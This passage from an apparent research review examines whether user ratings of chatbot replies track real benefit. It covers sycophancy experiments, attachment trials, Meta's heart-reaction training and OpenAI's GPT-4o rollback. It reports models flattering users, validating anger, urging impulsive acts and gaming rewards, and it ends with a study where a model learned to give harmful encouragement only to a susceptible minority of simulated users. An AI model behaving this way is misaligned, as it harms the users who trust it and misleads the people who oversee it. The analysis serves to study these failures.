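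Other results suggest that participants didn't recognise the endorsement as flattery. They often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who thought an adviser more objective were also more affected by its endorsement. Participants rated a reply's quality 0.64 points lower when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but this didn't reliably weaken the effect on their judgment.

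Letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict suggest an effect of sycophantic advice that the ratings don't measure. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Neither the letters nor the stated intentions show whether anyone in a real conflict went on to apologise.

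### Warmth without agreement

The most direct test of whether users mainly want kindness is the experiment that varied tone. Its warm replies expressed emotion, used informal language and suggested a personal connection, while its neutral ones did not. Endorsement raised perceived quality, trust in the adviser's ability and the intention to return, but warmth had no significant effect on any of the three. A company that makes its replies warm may therefore still lose ratings when those replies need to disagree with users.

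A warm reply that disapproved of the user's behaviour was therefore rated lower than one that endorsed it. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit from warmth, since the margin of error was about a third of a point for endorsement and probably similar for warmth. Participants were also imagining themselves in someone else's conflict, and sympathy may matter more to a person who is actually upset. Tone did affect trust in the adviser's integrity, which endorsement raised less when the reply was warm.

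Arena votes suggest that tone matters more. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends style control to emojis and tone. A language model labelled the tone of the assistant's replies in each conversation, from very negative to very positive, and was told to ignore whether the subject itself was cheerful. Very positive replies won 64% of contests against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except negative. Controlling for tone, emojis and formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick model that Meta had tuned for conversation, and raised the rank of Claude 3.7.

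Arena notes that the analysis is observational and that positive replies may also have been better. It reports that positive tone still had a strong effect when it left formatting out of the equation. This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because the estimate for tone could then include part of the effect of formatting, as the estimate for lists did with length in LMSYS's analysis. Tone is also hard to separate from endorsement, since a reply that tells the employee to send her email will usually sound more cheerful than one that tells her not to.

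*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating warmth from agreement. It compares preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies more often contained emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy, and more often used indirect language, such as suggestions instead of instructions. People therefore seem to have preferred a gentle manner, but the replies they preferred were no more likely to accept the user's assumptions without question.

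That result may partly reflect a lack of choice. In the same paper, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies to advice questions, compared with 60% for humans. If the replies in the preference datasets were like those models' replies, few pairs would have contained one reply that challenged the user and one that didn't. The analysis also didn't measure whether the preferred replies endorsed what the user had done, which is what mattered in the experiments.

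*FIGS* (2026) objects to treating emotional validation as a sign of sycophancy at all. The measure used in *Social Sycophancy* counts any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even when the reply goes on to give correct, independent advice. *FIGS* also tested cold replies, written to score as low as possible on validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. These replies passed as non-sycophantic, but most failed a separate test of whether they acknowledged the user's feelings appropriately. By this standard, a person who prefers a sympathetic reply may be choosing the better one.

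The experiment and the preference data can both be right. When two replies give similar advice, the warmer one may win because little else separates them. When one reply says the user behaved well and the other says she behaved badly, that difference may outweigh the tone. This explanation would fit the evidence, but it is a guess, and it may not hold for ratings of single replies.

### When flattery gains nothing

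Praise is the least studied of the four features. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the closest test, using the same rewriting method as in their experiments on length and lists. They generated 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and produced a more and a less flattering version of a reply to each. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

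The flattering versions mixed agreement, praise and warmth, so the result doesn't show the effect of praise alone. In the paper's example, about the benefits of exercise, the reply says the user is "absolutely right to ask" and calls her question insightful. With 100 pairs, the true figure for people could be about ten points higher or lower. A figure near 50% could also mean that flattery pleased some people and annoyed others. Even so, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that people reward any flattery they get.

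The flattery in that experiment was also very obvious, while the participants who discussed their conflicts often mistook endorsement for objectivity. This may be why endorsement raised ratings and open flattery did not. The two studies also differ in many other ways, including the topics and whether people saw one reply or two, so testing this explanation would require varying only how noticeable the flattery is. Agreement with false claims may follow a similar pattern, since people in the misconception experiment rejected it more reliably when the mistake was easier to see.

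Flattery can put users off outside an experiment. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and Cheng and colleagues describe the withdrawal in *Social Sycophancy* as a response to public concern about sycophancy. But people who complain in public are self-selected, like people who click a thumbs button, so the complaints don't show what share of users disliked the update. Some users became attached to GPT-4o, and Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from people who had come to depend on it.

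Some users want to be challenged, or even insulted. In the arena data on tone, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where a polite reply would miss the point. The less agreeable reply won in about a fifth of the arena pairs that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary analysis of arena votes, Caoui (2025) finds that tastes differ mainly over features of style, including tone. Caoui infers tastes from the prompts people type, so the analysis can't show whether the same person consistently prefers a blunt assistant.

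### Topic, stakes and the user's mood

Whether agreement improves a reply's rating depends on what the claim is about. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured agreement with valid factual claims, but when users made unsupported claims about themselves, they favoured the less validating reply by 7.7 points. Arena voters might judge replies to these unsupported personal claims differently, but there were too few examples to tell.

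The effect of stakes differs between datasets. As the consequences of a claim rose from low to high, the preference for the more agreeable reply grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in the arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. In Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. Perhaps people with serious problems of their own want support, while crowdworkers imagining those problems become more careful. If so, paid raters' preferences would poorly predict thumbs ratings in the conversations where bad advice does the most harm. The experiments on real conflicts can't settle this, because the researchers steered participants towards fairly low-stakes disputes.

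In the preference data, the more validating reply had a larger advantage when the user's messages showed little openness to disagreement. The employee who pastes in a furious email is probably not open to it at that moment, and might rate the same cautious reply higher a day later. By contrast, none of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, such as age, personality or experience with AI, reliably changed how much sycophancy raised the ratings in their experiments.

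There is less evidence about how people respond to repeated flattery. Users might tire of an assistant that calls every question insightful, just as arena voters became harder to please over time. They might also come to expect approval and give lower ratings to an assistant that withholds it. A single reply or an eight-turn chat is too short to distinguish these possibilities, although one trial has followed people using sycophantic assistants for three weeks.

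## Ratings and what happens to users later

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most direct evidence from real thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated interactions with Claude between October 2024 and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled how much each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in conversations with moderate or severe potential to the overall share of 79.8%. They separately examined conversations where the user's messages suggested that the distortion had already happened.

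| What the conversation could distort | Example | Positive share where the potential was moderate or severe | Positive share where the distortion had visibly happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms that colleagues are conspiring against the user | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The assistant declares a partner toxic and the user in the right | Above average | Well below average |
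| Actions | The assistant scripts messages to an ex-partner, and the user sends them | Above average | Well below average |

People usually know when they regret a message, but not when they hold a false belief. A man whose ex-partner blocks him after he sends a message the assistant wrote knows that it went badly. If the assistant instead persuades him that the police are watching him, he thinks it has told him the truth. Most users in such cases kept believing what they had been told, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. A company that monitors thumbs-down ratings may therefore learn of bad drafts long before it learns of delusions.

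But the way the researchers identified these cases exaggerates the contrast. The signs of distorted actions and value judgments often included regret, so those users were dissatisfied almost by definition. The signs of distorted beliefs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a satisfied user is more likely to write.

The result for potential distortion doesn't depend on such remarks, but it has other weaknesses. Conversations with this potential became more common after May 2025. Ratings of all conversations also rose, from about 74% positive in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% from June 2025 onwards. Sharma and colleagues compared the flagged conversations with one average for the whole period, so they may be above it partly because more of them are recent.

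Differences in how often satisfied users click could also produce a gap. If they were 25% more likely to click thumbs-up in these conversations than elsewhere, the positive share would be 83% instead of 79.8%, even if the same proportion of users were satisfied. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so the mix of topics probably doesn't explain it.

The labels are also rough. Over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can put a conversation that a person would call mild into the flagged group as moderate. The labels cover the whole conversation up to the rated reply, while the user rated only that reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

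If the assistant invented the policy in the employee's case, her conversation would count as having severe potential to distort beliefs, because the researchers put fabricated information in that category. Such conversations make up only 0.076% of ordinary Claude conversations, so a company could have a serious problem in them without any visible change in its overall share of positive ratings.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

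Nobody contacted the Claude users later to ask how things had turned out. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did follow people over time in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of three assistants or to none. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic one supported the user's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one argued back.

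Participants with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long. They chose from 16 topics that the researchers had designed around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical approval could do some harm in these situations, so the trial probably shows larger effects than everyday use would. The trial also included a neutral assistant, which the shorter experiments lacked because they compared endorsement only with disapproval.

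After each conversation, participants answered survey questions rather than giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those who used the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice than those who used either of the other assistants. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over the three weeks. Their other ratings stayed level or fell slightly, so there was little sign that they were tiring of the flattery.

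Later outcomes were less favourable. The table shows effect sizes ($d$), the differences between group averages divided by the typical spread among people.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower, $d$ = 0.20 |
| Inclination to ask the assistant for advice, relative to close friends and family | Higher, $d$ = 0.19 |
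| Time spent with other people | No clear difference, $d$ = −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference, $d$ = −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference, $d$ = 0.01 |

The difference in social satisfaction was small, with averages of 5.51 for the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 for the neutral one on a scale from 1 to 7. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the neutral assistant would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues planned this measurement in advance but classed it as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. Because the result compares two assistants, the neutral one may have raised satisfaction rather than the sycophantic one lowering it.

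One possible explanation for the drop in social satisfaction is that people began to compare their friends with the assistant. Participants with the neutral assistant felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop. The gap itself was not randomly assigned, so the analysis can't show that it caused the drop.

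Another possible explanation is that participants came away thinking worse of the people they had discussed. The researchers tested this on another 1,099 people and found no increase in blame after a single conversation. That is some evidence against it, though a dozen conversations might have a different effect.

A company choosing between these assistants by their session ratings would have picked the sycophantic one. Users may have rated it higher partly because "helpful" covers comfort as well as advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic assistant scored well above the neutral one for emotional support and recognising the user's strengths, but not for practical information. If the employee is upset about her weekends, comfort benefits her even if the advice is no better.

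Ibrahim and colleagues also tested which assistant people would choose for themselves. They had 500 people describe a personal situation and briefly discuss it with each of the three assistants, whose styles were unlabeled. When asked which one they would most want to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with about a third expected by chance.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were also more likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that theirs was easiest to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

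In the earlier experiments on conflicts, by contrast, people often described sycophantic replies as objective. They had seen only one kind of assistant, so flattery may be easier to recognise when people can compare assistants. Even then, many seem to prefer it, though the exchanges lasted only three turns and almost half of the participants chose something else.

### Liking an assistant and becoming attached to it

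An assistant can also win people over by being friendly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with the user. They made five versions of one model using a steering vector, which adjusts the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait by a chosen amount. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotions and talked about itself.

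The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the assistant was, from 0 to 100. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones.

| Measure | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones |
| --- | --- |
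| Engaging, first session | About 11 points higher |
| Engaging, twentieth session | About 4 points higher |
| Likeable, average over the month | 5.4 points higher |
| Helpful, average over the month | No clear difference (0.2 points) |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship, after the month | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional and social health, after the month | No clear difference |

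People gradually lost interest in the friendlier versions and came to like the colder ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate people's long-term approval of a relationship-seeking assistant. In their data, the preference for the friendlier versions shrank but did not reverse. A company that relied on first-session ratings would have picked the version that people still found more engaging a month later, but it would have expected an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained.

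Sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, instead rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the friendlier versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose their daily access. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", as when people keep checking their phones without much pleasure. About 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them. Some people would show this pattern by chance, because the trends in each person's answers are noisy.

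None of this measurably improved or worsened participants' health or loneliness. The friendlier versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points on average, but this benefit shrank over the month. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or politics. The personal conversations were more likeable at first, but people who had them ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 of a standard deviation). They were no worse off than a separate group who had chatted only once, so the researchers see a missed opportunity rather than direct harm.

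The results depended heavily on how the question was worded. The friendlier versions scored higher on engagement and likeability, but people didn't find them more helpful, a difference that a single thumbs button would hide. Helpfulness ratings did rise in the trial of sycophantic assistants, but those assistants took the user's side, while the friendlier versions mainly tried to be a friend. This fits the earlier experiment, in which endorsement raised the perceived quality of a reply and a warm tone did not.

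### Asking an assistant instead of a person

Many people act on the advice AI gives them. Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied people who had 20-minute conversations with an AI about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Tailored to you* that these people reported following the AI's advice. Sharma and colleagues report that the trial found no lasting improvement in well-being. The fact that people followed advice is therefore weak evidence that it did them good.

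Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a trial in which 992 people talked to an assistant about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version was given no information about the user, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third received a profile drawn from a long survey. Participants found all three versions more useful as the days went by, with no clear difference between them.

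The versions did differ in what happened later. People who had used either of the first two became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People whose assistant had the survey profile showed no such drop for friends and experts. They ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than users of the version that knew nothing, and 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends, though the difference for friends could be due to chance. An A/B test that compared only usefulness ratings would have missed these differences.

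One explanation they offer is that an assistant quoting a stored profile feels more like a machine, and so is less of a substitute for a friend. The finding needs to be replicated, since they compared many outcomes and didn't test this explanation. Every participant used an assistant, so the drop itself might partly come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

A longer trial supports the idea that personal conversations change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned what participants talked about, then asked whether they would choose an AI to talk about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, so participants could choose both.

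| Assigned subject | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything the user liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Most people still wanted to talk to a human. The preference for AI grew when conversations were personal or open-ended, but not when people discussed non-personal subjects, so getting used to ChatGPT doesn't seem to be enough to explain the increase. The final sample was less than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who disliked daily chatting were probably more likely to leave. Participants also only reported their preferences and may not have acted on them.

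Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments in which participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. People who preferred an AI and got one rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human. People who preferred a human but got the AI mostly rated it no higher than the human conversations.

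The AI's replies showed similar empathy towards both groups, according to a language model that scored them, so the ratings partly reflected what people had wanted beforehand. Most people who click a thumb in a chat assistant chose to use it. Their ratings may therefore be a good guide to how satisfied current users are, but a poor guide to how the same replies would suit someone who would rather have talked to a friend.

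Even people who had asked for a human became more likely to choose the AI after talking to it. Overall, 70.1% of participants who had talked to the AI would choose it next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People can therefore come to strongly prefer returning to an AI without rating it especially highly. That preference may be reasonable if they found the AI less judgmental than expected and available late at night.

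### Ratings and return visits

Companies can easily observe whether users return, so they often use retention as a sign that a product benefits people. Han and colleagues tested whether reactions on a user's first day with Meta AI predicted activity between days 8 and 14. They adjusted for other factors, including how many prompts the user wrote and how often they generated images that day. The results are in odds, the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning. The last column converts the odds into percentages for a group in which 40% would otherwise return, a figure chosen only for illustration.

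| Ten percentage points more on the first day | Change in the odds of returning | Share returning, if it would otherwise be 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts | +8% | 41.9% |
| Thumbs-ups | +5% | 41.2% |
| Thumbs-downs | −7% | 38.3% |

All three links are statistically reliable but small. If the measure is the share of all replies that get a thumbs-up, a user who got 20 replies on the first day would need to give two more thumbs-ups to raise it by ten percentage points. That is a lot when most people never rate anything, and that increase is associated with only about one more returning user in a hundred.

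The analysis also can't show that replies good enough to earn a thumbs-up bring people back. Someone who arrives excited about AI may give more thumbs-up ratings and return more often, whatever the assistant writes. A person who needs help with a long project has a reason to return, and may also get replies that are easier to like. Adjusting for the number of prompts removes some differences between people, but not differences in enthusiasm or need.

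Han and colleagues gave the link between hearts and retention as one reason for training on hearts. They consider hearts a practical proxy for satisfaction but don't claim that hearts measure it directly. They also warn that retention is hard to predict from individual replies.

Even if good ratings did cause people to return, their return wouldn't show that they had benefited. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier versions left people wanting more AI companionship with no measurable gain in health. If those people acted on that wish, their continued use would appear as a success on a retention chart. People can also stop using an assistant because it helped them, as the employee might if clear advice let her settle the rota with her manager.

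### Learning and progress towards goals

Benefit is easier to measure in education, because teachers can test what students know. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students learned more with the AI but their satisfaction didn't clearly change. It was about 0.10 standard deviations lower with the AI, with a margin of error from 0.29 lower to 0.10 higher. Engagement, which instructors tracked through attendance, homework or time spent online, didn't clearly change either. The satisfaction scores came from end-of-term evaluations of the course or the instructor, not ratings of the AI's replies, but a university that judged the AI by these scores alone would have had no reason to keep it.

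Ratings of a tutor's individual messages can also miss good teaching. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) analysed about 10,000 student submissions and tried to predict which feedback from an AI tutor students would rate as highly helpful. The best predictor was how students engaged with the feedback, while most measures of its teaching quality had weak or inconsistent links with the ratings. The ratings still had some use, since students consistently preferred a later version of the tutor to the baseline. But the two versions ran in different semesters, and students who find feedback helpful don't necessarily learn more from it.

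Ratings and later benefit agreed better in a trial of career coaching. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. Some first discussed their goals with an AI coach built on Claude, some first answered written questions on the same themes, and some only typed in their goals. Participants rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10 right afterwards and reported their progress about two weeks later.

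People who gave higher scores at the start tended to report more progress, with a correlation of 0.30. This link is modest, since the early score accounts for about 9% of the differences in progress. Both measures were self-reports, so some of the link may come from cheerful people giving high answers to everything. The correlation also combines all three groups, so it partly reflects the differences between them.

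| Comparison | Satisfaction right after setting goals | Progress two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI coach and no support | Coach higher, $d$ = 0.86 | Coach higher, $d$ = 0.33 |
| AI coach and written questions | Coach higher, $d$ = 0.52 | No clear difference, $d$ = 0.08 |

Satisfaction was higher with the coach than with no support, and so was progress. Satisfaction was also much higher with the coach than with the written questions, although people made about as much progress with either. The margin of error on the difference in progress between those two is roughly 0.27 in each direction, so the trial was too small to rule out a modest advantage for the coach. It also lost many participants, and the analysis covers 323 of the original 517.

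The coach may have been popular partly for the same reason it was useful. People who had talked to it felt more accountable for their progress, and those who felt more accountable tended to give higher satisfaction scores and report more progress. Participants had also chosen their own goals, so they knew what they wanted and could probably tell whether the conversation had made their plans clearer.

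By the two-week follow-up, the coach no longer had a statistically clear lead over the written questions in satisfaction. After two weeks of working on their goals, people gave scores that matched the progress results better than their first-day scores did.

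## What happens when a model is trained on ratings

The researchers in these trials collected ratings but did not use them to change the assistants. Training on ratings makes a model write more replies like the ones that scored well, whatever the reason for their scores. If good replies have often ended with a friendly farewell, a model can raise its score by writing better replies or just by adding farewells.

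### How training amplifies a small preference

In one common method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developers train the model to write more like the winner. Suppose that 5% of a model's replies contain a farewell, and that the reward model always scores a reply with a farewell slightly higher. If the model writes four replies to each prompt, the chance that the winner contains a farewell is

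$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^4 \approx 18.5\%.$$

If the model learned to match the winners exactly, farewells would appear in about 19% of its replies after one round, 56% after two and 96% after three. Even a tiny score advantage for farewells would be enough, since only the order of the four scores matters. Real reward models are less consistent, and developers usually limit how far a model can move from its starting point, so a habit normally spreads more slowly.

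A model is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as one form of this, in which the model exploits a feature that happened to accompany high reward in the training data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that training should increase sycophancy if sycophantic replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies the model already writes. Such replies could therefore become more common even if their average score is mediocre, as long as a few very persuasive ones keep getting top scores. The paper also reports that this imbalance predicted the direction in which several models' behaviour drifted. A company could measure the imbalance before it starts training.

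OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of amplification, although the reward came from a personality setting and not from user ratings. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to adopt a playful "Nerdy" personality when users selected it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for this personality tended to be higher for replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other replies to the same problem. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or roughly 78 times as many per reply as the rest of its output.

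Mentions of the creatures also spread to replies written without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused the model's replies as training examples. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but its next model was already in training and had the same habit. Staff could search for the word "goblin", but a slight increase in how readily a model takes the user's side would be much harder to find.

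### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta's work on heart reactions is the most detailed public account of training on users' reactions to single replies. Han and colleagues first built a reward model to predict whether a user would attach a heart to a reply. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%.

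The predictor scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts also forecast the results of live tests well. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's model, that average had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so this result couldn't show how accurate the predictor would be once a model was trained to score well on it.

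The predictor was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

Meta then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three also had a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on annotators' pairwise choices. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the best one. Finally, it randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

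| Result | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is about 280 more hearts per million prompts. Even with the heaviest weight, more than 99.8% of replies got no heart, so the result doesn't mean that 28% more users were satisfied. Since hearts often close a conversation, a model that says goodbye more often may also get more hearts from users who were already satisfied.

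The gain at the lower weight is less certain. The published margin of error runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million prompts, but that range was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Meta randomised users rather than prompts, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the true margin is probably wider and might include no gain. The result for the heavier weight, with a margin of 187 to 374, is much more certain.

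Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of them would change only the percentages. The differences between scores are more informative. If the published scores are on the usual Bradley–Terry scale, annotators would prefer a typical reply from the untrained version to one from the 0.1 version about 52% of the time, which is a very small loss, and to one from the 0.3 version about 56% of the time, which is noticeable.

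Farewells increased far more than hearts did. With the heaviest weight, about 20,800 more replies per million contained "bye", while hearts rose by about 280 per million. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. At that rate, the extra farewells would account for only about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Farewells worded differently may have added some, but most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

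Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without the heart reward. The 0.3 version sometimes repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the furious email example, a model with these habits might wish the employee a wonderful weekend when it should ask whether she has read the policy.

### The case for a modest weight

Han and colleagues still think that the heart reward is worth using. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and their tastes may differ from those of users, who bring their own goals. User reactions also cost the company almost nothing to collect. When the heart reward had a weight of 0.1, the researchers saw more hearts, only a small loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes, although the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled.

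Researchers also tested whether judgments of single replies contain enough information to train a reward model. They took a public Anthropic dataset of pairwise choices, randomly removed one reply from each pair, and labelled the remaining one good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on complete pairs, and the gap shrank as the number of examples grew. This supports using thumbs ratings, since it means a company can train a reward model without showing users two replies. But every reply in the experiment had a label, whereas a live product gets labels only from the users who choose to click.

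The argument about annotators is strongest for tone, since a user knows best whether a reply felt cold to her. It is weaker for facts, which the heart predictor could barely judge. The argument also makes the fall in helpfulness harder to interpret, because the helpfulness score predicts what annotators like. If their tastes are a poor guide, the fall may overstate what users lost. The experiment didn't measure whether users finished what they were doing or came back later, so it can't show which of the two scores better reflected users' interests.

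Han and colleagues recommend using the predictor in launch decisions only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also suggest combining the rewards so that a reply earns nothing for its expected hearts unless it scores well on helpfulness. That might remove the incentive to say goodbye in the middle of a conversation while still allowing it at the end.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

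OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is less informative about causes, because the company changed several things at once, but it involved actual thumbs ratings and a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a reward for good thumbs ratings. According to the company's early assessment, this reward and the update's other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

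A new reward can have this effect even if the primary one stays exactly the same. Take two replies to the employee, with made-up scores:

| Reply | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with thumbs weight $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait a day and check the policy | 3 | 1 | $3 + w$ |
| You're right, send it | 2 | 3 | $2 + 3w$ |

Training favours the cautious reply as long as $w$ is below 0.5. Above that, it favours the agreeing reply, although the primary reward still scores the cautious one higher by the same margin.

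Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Such replies could easily have harmed someone like the employee with the furious email.

OpenAI had several chances to notice this before the launch. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because the users' reactions were positive, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

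The A/B test was a weaker check than it may have seemed, because one of its measures was thumbs ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result on that measure was likely whether or not the replies had improved. The test also looked at side-by-side choices and patterns of use, but people tend to favour agreement in those too.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't say which signal revealed the problem.

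It is unclear how much the thumbs reward was to blame. In its first post on the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account also lists changes to memory and the use of fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects remarks by two OpenAI employees giving different explanations. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models there, said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when incorporating user feedback.

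Neither of OpenAI's posts compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward, a comparison that would answer the question. The thumbs reward probably contributed, since OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable replies. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for users' well-being, takes the rollback as a sign that such failures are not rare edge cases. One episode with several possible causes can't establish how common these failures are, but it shows that a large developer's usual checks can miss one.

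OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add sycophancy to its launch tests. In August 2025, it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but didn't explain the change. For a ChatGPT update that October, it added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on the assistant. Tests like these can catch problems that users don't complain about, but only if someone has thought to test for them.

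### Targeting a susceptible minority

The GPT-4o update made the model flatter users in general, and people noticed within days. A model that misbehaved with only a few users would be harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings can produce such a model, at least when other language models simulate the users.

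The researchers took a small Llama model that already had safety training and trained it further with a method designed for single replies labelled good or bad, like thumbs data. After each round, the updated model talked to the simulated users again and learned from their new ratings. In one setting, the users described personal problems. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to do something harmful. When only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation. It gave them harmful encouragement while continuing to treat the other users properly.

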